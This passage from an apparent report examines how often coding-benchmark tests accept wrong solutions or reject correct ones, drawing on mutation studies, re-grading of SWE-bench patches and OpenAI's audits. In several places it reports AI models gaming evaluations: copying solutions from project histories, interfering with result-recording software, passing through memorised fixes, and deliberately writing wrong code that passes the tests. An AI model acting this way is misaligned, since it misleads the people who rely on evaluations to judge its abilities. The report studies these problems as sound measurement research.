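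Kiele and colleagues tried this on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of exercises. They gave each of five models an exercise, a correct solution and the benchmark's original tests, and asked for a subtly wrong program that would pass those tests. The models had one attempt and could not run any code. When a program passed, the researchers checked that it was really wrong by running it against the extended tests for the same exercise. There are 80 times as many extended tests as original ones for HumanEval, and 35 times as many for MBPP.

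On HumanEval, 87.7% of the resulting programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, as did 79.1% on MBPP. For a rule-based tool, the figures were 4.4% and 5.7%. So the original tests have gaps on most of these exercises, and a current model can find them just by reading the tests. This is a good reason to keep tests hidden during an evaluation, though hiding them does not close the gaps.

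These rates do not estimate f for ordinary submissions, because the models were trying to exploit gaps in the tests. When the same models wrote subtle faults without seeing the tests, only 12.2% of the HumanEval programs passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. This is well below the 31% acceptance rate Iyengar found for GPT-4o's genuine wrong answers, also judged by extended tests. The comparison is rough, because the 12.2% is a share of everything the models wrote, including programs that didn't run or weren't wrong. But it suggests that planted faults can be easier to catch than the mistakes a strong model makes while trying to solve the task.

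### Measuring a benchmark's own tests

Few benchmark builders publish a mutation score for their tests. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reports one for its benchmark, LoLBench, whose 100 tasks ask agents to make large changes to systems such as CPython and Kubernetes. For each task, the agent gets the design proposal written by the project's developers, about 5,000 words on average, instead of a short bug report. The best agents tested completed 14% of the tasks.

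To make their mutants, Peng and colleagues first changed the proposal by removing a required feature, altering a required value or condition, or changing how the program should carry out a step. Language models then modified the reference solution to follow the altered proposal. Each mutant had to pass all the regression tests, and its record had to describe a situation in which it would behave differently from the reference solution. After AI judges and expert reviewers examined the candidates, 1,688 mutants remained, 71% of them with an altered value or condition.

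The original fail-to-pass tests rejected 1,031 of the mutants, a mutation score of 61.08%. The other 657 also passed the regression tests, so the grader would have marked them as correct solutions. The team then had AI agents write tests for the surviving mutants and for code that the existing tests did not reach. With 754 additional tests, the suite rejected 1,620 mutants, or 95.97%, and 68 survived.

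The first score is more informative. The original tests predate the mutants, so 61.08% is a fair measure of how well they detect faults their writers had not seen. The agents wrote most of the new tests to reject these particular mutants, and the team kept such a test only if it rejected its target. The score of 95.97% therefore shows that the repair worked on the known gaps. To measure how well the enlarged suite detects new faults, Peng and colleagues would have needed a second set of mutants that the test writers had not seen, and they do not report one.

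The difference could be large enough to affect a capability claim. Suppose a model scored 73% and wrong solutions passed as often as these mutants did. The model must have solved at least 72% of the tasks correctly if it was scored with the enlarged suite, which 4% of mutants passed, but possibly as few as 56% if it was scored with the original suite, which 39% passed.

The agents' actual failures were probably much easier to catch than the planted faults. The 28 combinations of model and software that Peng and colleagues tested passed an average of 3.4% of the tasks under the enlarged suite. Even if all those passes were false, the grader would have accepted few wrong attempts. Most failed solutions missed far more than one requirement, often because the agent had changed only some of the necessary files. The mutation score will matter more when agents can complete most of a proposal but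 get one condition wrong.

SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests of an existing benchmark, likewise used mutants to decide which new tests to write.

### Real wrong submissions instead of mutants

Researchers can avoid the question of whether mutants resemble real mistakes by using wrong programs that people submitted in earnest to programming contests. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built TC-Bench from archives of contest submissions. They began with 3,321 problems and more than 2.2 million right and wrong submissions, and ended with 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs.

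Luo and colleagues discarded so many programs because most wrong submissions repeat a few common mistakes. A mediocre test suite can reject nearly all of these submissions and still miss every rare mistake. The team therefore recorded which of the contest's tests each program failed, writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose program A has the record 001, program B has 010 and program C has 011. C fails exactly the tests that A and B fail between them, so it adds no new pattern of failure. The three records form a matrix of *rank* 2, so two programs are enough to represent it. Where they had a choice, the team looked for programs whose failures overlapped as little as possible. They had already removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch those.

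The researchers then tried five published methods of generating tests with 13 language models. Tests from the best combination of method and model rejected only about 60% of the wrong programs. This figure applies to tests written by models, not to the contests' own tests, which reject all of these programs by definition. It still matters for benchmarks whose builders use models to write tests, as Peng and colleagues did.

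Luo and colleagues deliberately removed the easy and repetitive mistakes, so the 40% that got through is not an estimate of f for typical submissions. Their method also counts a program as wrong only if it failed the contest's tests, so any mistake those tests missed is either absent from the collection or present in a program labeled "correct".

### Two benchmarks that grade tests written by models

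Two benchmarks from 2026, SWE-Mutation and TestSuiteBench, also report low mutation scores. Both grade tests that AI models write rather than the tests in existing benchmarks, so their scores are not evidence that coding benchmarks have weak tests.

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from 800 tasks, 500 of them from SWE-bench Verified. An AI agent explored each project, read the benchmark's tests and introduced faults into the reference solution, for a total of 2,636 mutants. The team kept a mutant only if it failed at least one of the benchmark's fail-to-pass tests. The benchmark's tests therefore reject every mutant in the collection, so the collection cannot reveal faults that those tests miss.

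The models' own tests did much worse, detecting on average 71.04% of conventional mutants and only 39.81% of the new ones. Part of this drop comes from how Sun and colleagues chose the mutants. They had a model write ten test suites for each task and favoured the mutants that those suites most often missed. Realistic faults may well be harder to find too, but a mutation score can depend heavily on the choice of mutants, even when the same models write the tests.

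In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. They made about 74 mutants of each application, and each mutant breaks one requirement in the specification. Most are very narrow: for 73% of them, only one test in the reference suite detects the fault.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with a mutation score of 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. Yet about 95% of the tests these two agents wrote were valid, meaning that the reference program passed them. When the same agents wrote the applications instead, their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests. So they could follow the specifications well, but their tests missed many of the ways a program might violate those specifications. In one example, a command had to accept several file paths, and the mutant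 ignored every path after the first. Opus caught it by writing a test with two paths, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one path.

Benchmark builders who let a model write the tests can end up with tests that accept the reference solution and look sensible to a reviewer but miss about half of a set of carefully planted faults.

### What a high score leaves open

A mutation score does not measure false rejection. A test that fails every program, including the correct one, would reject all the mutants and score 100%. Egashira and colleagues prevented this by discarding tests that the reference program fails. That is a sensible minimum, but the scikit-learn test that requires an exact warning would remain, because the reference solution contains that warning.

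A stronger check needs several correct solutions written independently. Luo and colleagues took these from the contest archives and included eight for each problem. A GitHub issue usually has only one merged fix, so the builder of a benchmark like SWE-bench would have to pay for the others. Until someone does, a high mutation score can support a claim that a model has a capability, but it gives little support to an argument that the model lacks one.

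The score also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Peng and colleagues derived their faults from the written requirements, so their set would not include a solution that met every requirement but opened a security hole. The method also assumes that a submission passes because of how it behaves under the tests. A model can instead get credit by copying the answer from its environment or interfering with the software that records the results, and no planted fault imitates this. Researchers need a different kind of experiment to study such behavior, such as ImpossibleBench, which alters the tests rather than the solutions to see whether models cheat.

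A general search of research preprints found no mutation study of a grader used to evaluate hacking or AI research, the capabilities most closely tied to safety decisions, although a more thorough search might find one. Where such a grader runs a submitted program, evaluators could apply the method almost unchanged. For example, if the task is to make training code faster, they could submit versions that run quickly but compute the wrong result, and count how many the grader accepts.

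## Re-grading accepted solutions with stronger tests

Researchers can check whether a benchmark has accepted wrong solutions by writing additional tests and running them on AI agents' solutions that the benchmark counted as correct. They then count how many fail. This shows what the original tests have wrongly accepted, whereas planted faults show what they could wrongly accept. Normally the reference solution must pass the new tests too, so that they do not contradict the benchmark's own example of a correct fix.

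Adding tests can lower the score of a fixed set of solutions but never raise it, because any solution that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one. Re-grading with added tests therefore can't show that a benchmark was too strict. Its value depends on whether the newly rejected solutions are wrong.

### Origins in program repair

The design comes from research on automated program repair, in which software searches for a change to a faulty program that makes its tests pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews that history. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from earlier repair systems. Some had never passed the intended tests, and others passed but broke something the program was supposed to do. One repaired program was the PHP interpreter, and the test setup allowed the patched interpreter to help determine whether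 its own tests passed.

The same year, Smith and colleagues gave automated repair systems one set of tests and judged their patches with a second, independently written set. On the small programs they studied, patches did better on the second set when the first was stronger. Some patches written by novice programmers also fitted the first set too closely.

EvalPlus applied the idea to language models in 2023 by enlarging HumanEval's tests about 80-fold. A model wrote some inputs, and a program altered them to produce many more. The researchers kept the inputs that the exercise allowed and ran the reference solution on them to get the expected answers. Stroebl and Iyengar later used the resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, to judge correctness. This method works well for single functions, but a new test for a SWE-bench task must fit into a large project and may depend on a database or on several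 files that work together.

### Three checks of SWE-bench

Aleithan and colleagues (2024) manually checked 251 patches from GPT-4 running in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search and edit a project's code. Martinez and Franch (2026) report in *What's in a Benchmark?* that 32 of the patches (12.75%) were wrong but had passed the tests. A careful reader can notice mistakes that no test covers, but someone has to read every new patch from scratch.

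Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first re-graded accepted patches with existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer changed along with the fix, so it can accept a patch that breaks something tested in another file. The researchers ran all of each project's test files on 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed. One patch changed how Django, a Python framework for websites, encodes session data in an older format, and Django's existing decoder was apparently incompatible with the result.

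This 7.8% is hard to dispute. The projects' own developers wrote the tests to protect behaviour they wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues ignored tests that only checked coding style, and reran the relevant tests 20 times to remove unreliable ones.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write tests on which the agent's patch and the reference solution would give different results. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches. A different result does not always mean the patch is wrong, because the test may, for example, use invalid input that the program was never specified to handle. The researchers therefore read 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

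One of the clear mistakes was in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had complained that creating an ordinary point failed with an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. Ordinary points now worked, but SymPy also accepted imaginary ones, which it should reject.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong. At the sample's rate of 22 wrong patches in 77, about 74 of the 260 differing patches would be wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but were not among the 260, which brings the total to 97 of the 877 accepted patches. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

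*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, and ran them on accepted patches from about 45 agents per benchmark. When an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results, two of the researchers read the patches and the test to decide whether the original tests had a gap. In one task, a function in the charting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both lists of coordinates had missing values, so it accepted an agent's patch that stopped with an error when only one list did. The team found gaps like this in 23 Lite tasks and in 26 Verified tasks, all 26 of which had passed the review by OpenAI's 93 developers.

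The team also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results from a printed log. The log reader could misread an entry that ran over more than one line, sometimes recording a comment as the name of a test. Fixing the log reader alone exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches on Verified and 64 on Lite. Adding the new tests brought the total to 345, with 169 on Verified and 176 on Lite. These patches are therefore evidence of both weak tests and a faulty log reader.

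### Why the rates differ

| Study | Accepted patches examined | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent | A reader's judgement | 12.75% |
| Wang and colleagues, existing tests | 877 from three agents | Failing any of the project's tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate | The same 877 | Failing those tests, or a reader's judgement projected from a sample | 11% |
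| Yu and colleagues, new tests on Verified | 584, all from the 26 tasks with gaps | Failing a new test after two researchers had reviewed it | 15.7% |

The 15.7% figure is high partly because it leaves out every task where the team found no gap. The patches also came from different agents. GPT-4 was weaker than the models behind most of the later patches, and Stroebl's results suggest that a weaker model's accepted answers are more often wrong.

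Even experts disagree about whether a patch is wrong. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Wu and colleagues decline to combine the published rates into one figure, which seems right because the samples and definitions vary so much.

These rates are all shares of accepted solutions, so none of them is f. A study that covers every task for each agent can provide an estimate of f because it also shows how many solutions the tests rejected.

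### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

*SWE-ABS*, released in March 2026, is the largest of these studies. Its team, which includes two of the UTBoost researchers, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests do not run. GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes new tests for unusual cases. It then checks the new tests for requirements that a correct patch might not meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program identifies lines that set values the changed code uses or that use values it sets. If the tests do not run some of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests that do. The search stays within the function or class that the fix changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project, such as the damage Wang and colleagues found by running every test file.

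The second stage uses mutation testing. GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches per task that still pass the original tests. Models then vote on whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference solution. When the team labelled 100 of these patches by hand, its labels agreed with the models' on 98. If a wrong patch also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If a patch that behaves like the reference solution fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

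One of these wrong patches is for the Astropy task about QDP files. It recognises commands in any mix of upper and lower case, but recognises the missing-value marker only as `NO` or `no`. The patch passes the original tests because they use only those two spellings, but it would fail on `No`. This is a real fault, since QDP is not case-sensitive. However, the user had complained only about commands, so a test for `No` would take the benchmark further from what the user asked for.

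In one Django task, the stronger tests rejected 25 submitted patches that had passed the original test. The task asks for a change in how Django starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. Django must pass the password in an environment variable, a setting that one program hands to another. Python accepts only text in these variables, so the reference solution, written by a human programmer, converts the password to text first. The 25 patches skip this conversion. They passed the original test because its password was already text, and they fail the new one because its password is a number. How serious this is depends on how likely anyone is to enter a password as a number. The summary of the task in *SWE-ABS* does not mention numeric passwords.

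Other rejected patches were plainly wrong. For example, the "save as new" button in Django's administration pages should appear for anyone allowed to add records. One agent's patch also required permission to change records, which hid the button from users who could add records but not change them.

### What the stronger tests rejected

The team collected patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the strengthened tests. The team calls a task strengthened if at least one patch that passed its original tests failed the new ones, and 251 of the 500 tasks met this definition. The average score fell by 14.56 points.

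The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean an unchanged order and 0 no relation. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them. When the team ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches, 24 agents changed rank even though the average score fell by only 0.7 points.

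The top agent's two scores also give an estimate of f. If the new tests are right, the agent failed to solve 37.8% of the tasks. The old tests rejected its solutions to 21.2% of the tasks and accepted wrong solutions to another 16.6%, so f was 16.6/37.8, or 44%. The same calculation for all 30 agents together gives 36%, close to the 39% of planted faults that LoLBench's original tests accepted, although the benchmark and the kind of mistake are different.

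The team also re-graded 29 models that worked through the same simple command-line agent, which makes it easier to compare strong models with weak ones. The last two columns follow from the published scores:

| Model | Old score | New score | Accepted patches now rejected | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 22% |
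| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

For each of the 29 models, between 21% and 34% of accepted patches failed the new tests, while f rose steeply with model ability. This fits Iyengar's finding on HumanEval that simple tests accept far more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's. But the same pattern would appear if the new tests wrongly rejected about a quarter of every model's correct patches, so it cannot show by itself that the rejected patches were wrong.

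Most of the strengthening came from asking GPT-5 for more tests, which alone strengthened 190 tasks. Tests for unexecuted code raised this to 198, and the wrong patches raised it to 251. The paper's text gives the last gain as 44 tasks, but its table and slides from the *SWE-ABS* team's conference presentation give 53. The small gain from running more code suggests that the original tests more often lacked a check on the result than left code unexecuted.

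The outcome also depends on which model writes the tests. GPT-5 and the open-weight model GLM-4.7 each strengthened the tests for 31 of 50 tasks, but the average score fell by 19.40 points with GPT-5's tests and by 15.93 with GLM-4.7's. A better test writer might lower scores further by finding more gaps or adding more unreasonable requirements. Wang and colleagues saw a larger difference between test generators on 133 accepted patches. The two existing generators they tried found no differences from the reference solution, while their own tool found at least one for 56 patches.

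### Harder tasks without stronger tests

A more difficult benchmark can still have weak tests. *SWE-ABS* applied its method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent scored 45.89%. It strengthened the tests for 97 of them, and the average score of the 13 available agents fell by 16.46 points.

The comparison with Verified is not exact. The team drew the 150 tasks only from those that at least one agent had passed, so every task had an accepted patch that could be rejected. The fall would be smaller on the whole benchmark, which also contains tasks that no agent has passed. However, patches from 13 agents are less likely to expose a gap in the tests than patches from 30.

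Still, the result is strong evidence against treating difficulty as a sign of good tests. A task can be hard because the agent must understand a large project and change many files, while the tests check only a few effects of those changes. When developers replace a benchmark because models score too highly on it, the new one leaves more room for scores to rise, but its tests may accept just as many wrong solutions.

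### Whether the new tests reject correct work

The main objection to all these figures is that stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. GPT-5 had access to the reference solution while writing the tests, so they could easily require details that one programmer chose but the task did not specify.

In one task, pytest, a program that runs Python tests, crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The reference solution fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed value to 42 characters, which the issue had not asked for, and one of GPT-5's tests rejected longer output. The team inspected the tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 with tests tied to the reference solution in this way, and revised or removed those tests before calculating the main results.

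*SWE-ABS* reports the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. But Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The latter is unknown, and could be much lower than 10.6% if most correct patches pass the faulty tests, or higher if the inspection missed others.

The team also reports results without the new tests for those 53 tasks. The new tests for the other 447 tasks rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total, and the average score fell by 11.22 points. The repaired tasks therefore account for the other 501 rejections, about 9.5 per task compared with 3.8 for the rest. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or the repaired tests may still be too strict.

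The team that wrote the tests also checked the repair, and *SWE-ABS* describes no outside review. One of its examples shows why a review would be useful. GPT-5 had written a test that required the exact wording of an Astropy error message, and then loosened it. The new version still requires the message to contain the words "expected" and "found", so a correct patch that worded the message differently would fail.

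The automatic safeguard, which loosens tests that reject a patch equivalent to the reference solution, is also limited. In the paper's example, the equivalent patch differs from the reference solution only in a missing comment, so it will pass any test that the reference solution passes, however narrow. Only a correct fix that takes a different approach can reveal that a test is too narrow.

Two members of the team also read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of mistake. They classed 47 as errors of logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, and put the rest in smaller categories. None of the published categories covers patches that were correct after all or whose correctness was unclear. Wang and colleagues could not judge the correctness of two thirds of their sample. The samples are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues selected patches that showed any difference in behaviour,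 but the contrast makes an independent reading of the rejected patches more important.

Wu and colleagues summarise an older study that did check its rejections. New tests flagged 16 program-repair patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten were wrong and six were false alarms. The sample is small and comes from another field, so it cannot be used to estimate the error rate of *SWE-ABS*, but it shows that false alarms can be common.

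Even if the stronger tests wrongly rejected many patches, the old tests would still have a serious problem. If half of the top agent's newly rejected patches were correct, the agent would have solved 70.5% of the tasks and failed 29.5%. The old tests would still have accepted wrong patches for 8.3% of all tasks, which is 28% of the tasks it failed. It is therefore fairly certain that the old tests accept many wrong patches, though the exact figure of 19.78% is uncertain.

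A better check would run the new tests on many correct and incorrect patches that nobody had used to write them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for model-written tests on 619 tasks from three benchmarks. Wu and colleagues report that tests from the best main setup failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution for 59.29% of the tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21% of the tasks. This is a demanding standard, but the gap shows that accepting the reference solution is weak evidence that a test will judge other patches correctly. *SWEPatchTest* cannot settle the dispute over *SWE-ABS*, however, because its labels for correct and incorrect patches come from the source benchmarks' own tests.

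Re-grading is cheap enough to become routine. *SWE-ABS* reports spending about $1,250 on model use for all 500 Verified tasks, excluding the time people spent inspecting the tests. Before claiming that a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer could re-grade the accepted solutions and use the lower score as a cautious estimate.

The lower score is much less suitable for arguing that a model lacks a capability. These studies examine only accepted patches, so they cannot find correct patches that the original tests rejected. The top agent failed 106 Verified tasks under the old tests, and re-grading leaves all of those failures in place. If a quarter of those patches were correct, the agent's true score would be about 67.5% instead of 62.2%, even if every new rejection was right. People have to examine the failures to find such patches, as OpenAI's audits did for some tasks. Any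 new test that rejects correct work makes the model look even weaker.

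## Expert reviews of tasks and solutions

Re-grading accepted patches cannot show how often tests reject correct work. For that, someone has to examine a model's failures and decide whether the model or the task was at fault. OpenAI has published two such reviews, of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and of SWE-Bench Pro in July. METR instead studied patches that had passed, asking the projects' maintainers whether they would accept them.

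### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem that any engineer reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws in the tests or the description that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

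In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how a solution was written. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of it. A user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A patch that corrects the diagrams without creating a function of that name fails, because the test file stops with an import error. The task had passed both SWE-bench's filter for tests that call newly added functions and OpenAI's 2024 review of every Verified task.

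In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. For one SymPy task, the human programmer had fixed three problems with a function in a single pull request, but the task described only the third. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit's 59.4% figure covers only the 138 audited tasks, so it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied it to the whole benchmark. The 16% is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks, though over-strict tests are probably rarer there, since o3 passed those tasks consistently. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated for all kinds of faulty task. Epoch based its estimate partly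 on the fact that the projects' maintainers had merged the fixes, which is good evidence that the reference solutions work but does not show that the tests would accept different ones.

Most of the flaws that OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Verified lowered scores rather than inflating them, because they made the tests reject correct patches. The audit could hardly have found many tests that accept wrong patches, since OpenAI selected tasks that a model had failed. On this evidence alone, SWE-bench Verified understates models' abilities, which undermines arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

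### Memorised tasks

A model that passed everything except the 82 flawed tasks would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Some of the best models' passes came from unfair tasks, so a score close to 83.6% does not show that they could solve nearly every fair one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark.

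OpenAI traced one of these passes to memory. The hidden tests in a Django task require a new setting called `edit_only`, but the description does not explicitly state this requirement. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced the setting around version 4.1, and then added it. The information came from release notes in its training data.

Remembering the reference solution especially helps a model when a test requires a detail missing from the task description. Two models may both fix the reported problem, but only the one that remembers the reference solution will use the name or setting the test requires. In the notation used earlier, memory raises a, the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, without raising t, the share of tasks the model can solve. A model that has seen the answers can therefore outrank an equally capable one that has not. A model may also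 recall the whole fix, and its pass is then weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar software.

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people then read the transcripts. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini, given only a task's identification number, recited details of the task's description and fix.

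These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples and not a count, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but gives no figure. Older benchmarks give some idea of how large the effect could be. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan. That study compared performance on the HumanEval and MBPP exercises most similar to a model's training data with performance on those least similar, and found gaps of 32–62.5%. Exercises that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier, which could explain part of the gap.

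### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's second audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had two groups review the flagged tasks. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real omission from a detail a programmer could work out from the project's conventions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task, forming their own view before looking at the filter's analysis.

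The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% summarises the two results. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, so the two reviews agreed better on whether a task was broken than one would expect from the totals. They agreed less well on why tasks were broken.

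In one of the clearest cases, the model had to write a function that prints entries in a book's table of contents. The description specifies the format down to the individual character and gives examples that begin with one space, but the hidden test requires two. A model that follows the instructions exactly will fail, and being better at programming would not help it discover the missing space.

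Other tasks had low-coverage tests, which can pass an incomplete solution. The agent-assisted review put these tasks at 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put them at 9.4%. Both figures are far below what re-grading suggests, as *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 97 of the 150 Pro tasks it examined. Reviewers are likely to miss weak tests because they have to imagine a wrong solution to notice a missing check, whereas they can see an unreasonable requirement by comparing a test with the description. The filter that flagged tasks also relied partly on records of failures, which do not include wrong patches that pass, and nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in depth.

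A model can pass a task even if it is broken. The best score on these 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks passed. If 200 tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 were broken, at least 105. Low-coverage tests, lucky guesses, memorised fixes and answers copied during the run could all have contributed. A developer therefore cannot correct a Pro score by adding 30 points for broken tasks, or by assuming that the model failed them all.

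OpenAI did not name a replacement when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* noted. The company called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### OpenAI's interest and the independent checks

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and it had something to gain from discrediting them. The Decoder pointed out in February that a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, particularly those of open-source models. OpenAI's commercial interest was clearer in July, when Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. After the change, Codex rose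 from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

However, Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The audits also embarrassed OpenAI, which had created one of the benchmarks and recommended the other. It matters more whether other people find the same flaws, but this is harder to check because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

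*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), an independent study from Purdue University, used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass a task's fail-to-pass tests. The models received the task description and the tests but not the reference solution, and the study flagged a task only if both models rated it too strict. On tasks that human reviewers had already judged, the method flagged 89% of those known to be too strict and 4% of those believed to be fair. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 public Pro tasks (35%).

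Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests for flagged Verified tasks and re-graded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 agents, of which 61% passed. Because looser tests can also accept wrong patches, the researchers forced Claude to loosen the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, for comparison, and 29% of failed patches passed. If the loosened tests on flagged tasks also accept 29% of wrong patches and all the correct ones, the Rogan-Gladen formula puts the share of failed patches that were correct at (61 − 29)/(100 − 29), or 45%. This rough estimate supports OpenAI's central claim that the tests reject many correct patches.

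Counting all the newly passing patches would add 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 points, to the score of each of the top 30 agents. *SWE-ABS* found an error of similar size in the opposite direction. An agent that passes 375 tasks scores 75%. If a fifth of those passes are wrong, as *SWE-ABS* suggests, 300 are right. Adding 33 to 60 wrongly rejected patches gives a true score of 67–72%. The headline score would then be only a few points too high, although the grader would have been wrong on more than 100 tasks. The grader's rate of accepting correct work, a, would be between 83% and 90%. Both estimates rely heavily on language models' judgement of what counts as correct, so this calculation indicates the scale of the errors and is not meant for correcting scores.

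The owners of SWE-Bench Pro have also re-examined it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a project of Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific change was to files that control the grading, for example so that the software would run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Many of those tasks may never have produced a wrong verdict. Without them, the total is 257 tasks, or 35%, close to what OpenAI's engineers found. A company launching a new version has a reason to find fault with the old one, but Scale AI had little reason to confirm a competitor's criticism of its product unless the criticism was largely right.

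| Review | Benchmark | Tasks found faulty | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, engineers | Verified | 82 of the 138 audited | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two models | Verified | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Pro | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Pro | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two models | Pro | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, leaving out changes to grading files only | Pro | 257 | 35% |

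The rows do not count exactly the same flaws. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for over-strict tests, while the other reviews of Pro also covered weak tests and misleading descriptions.

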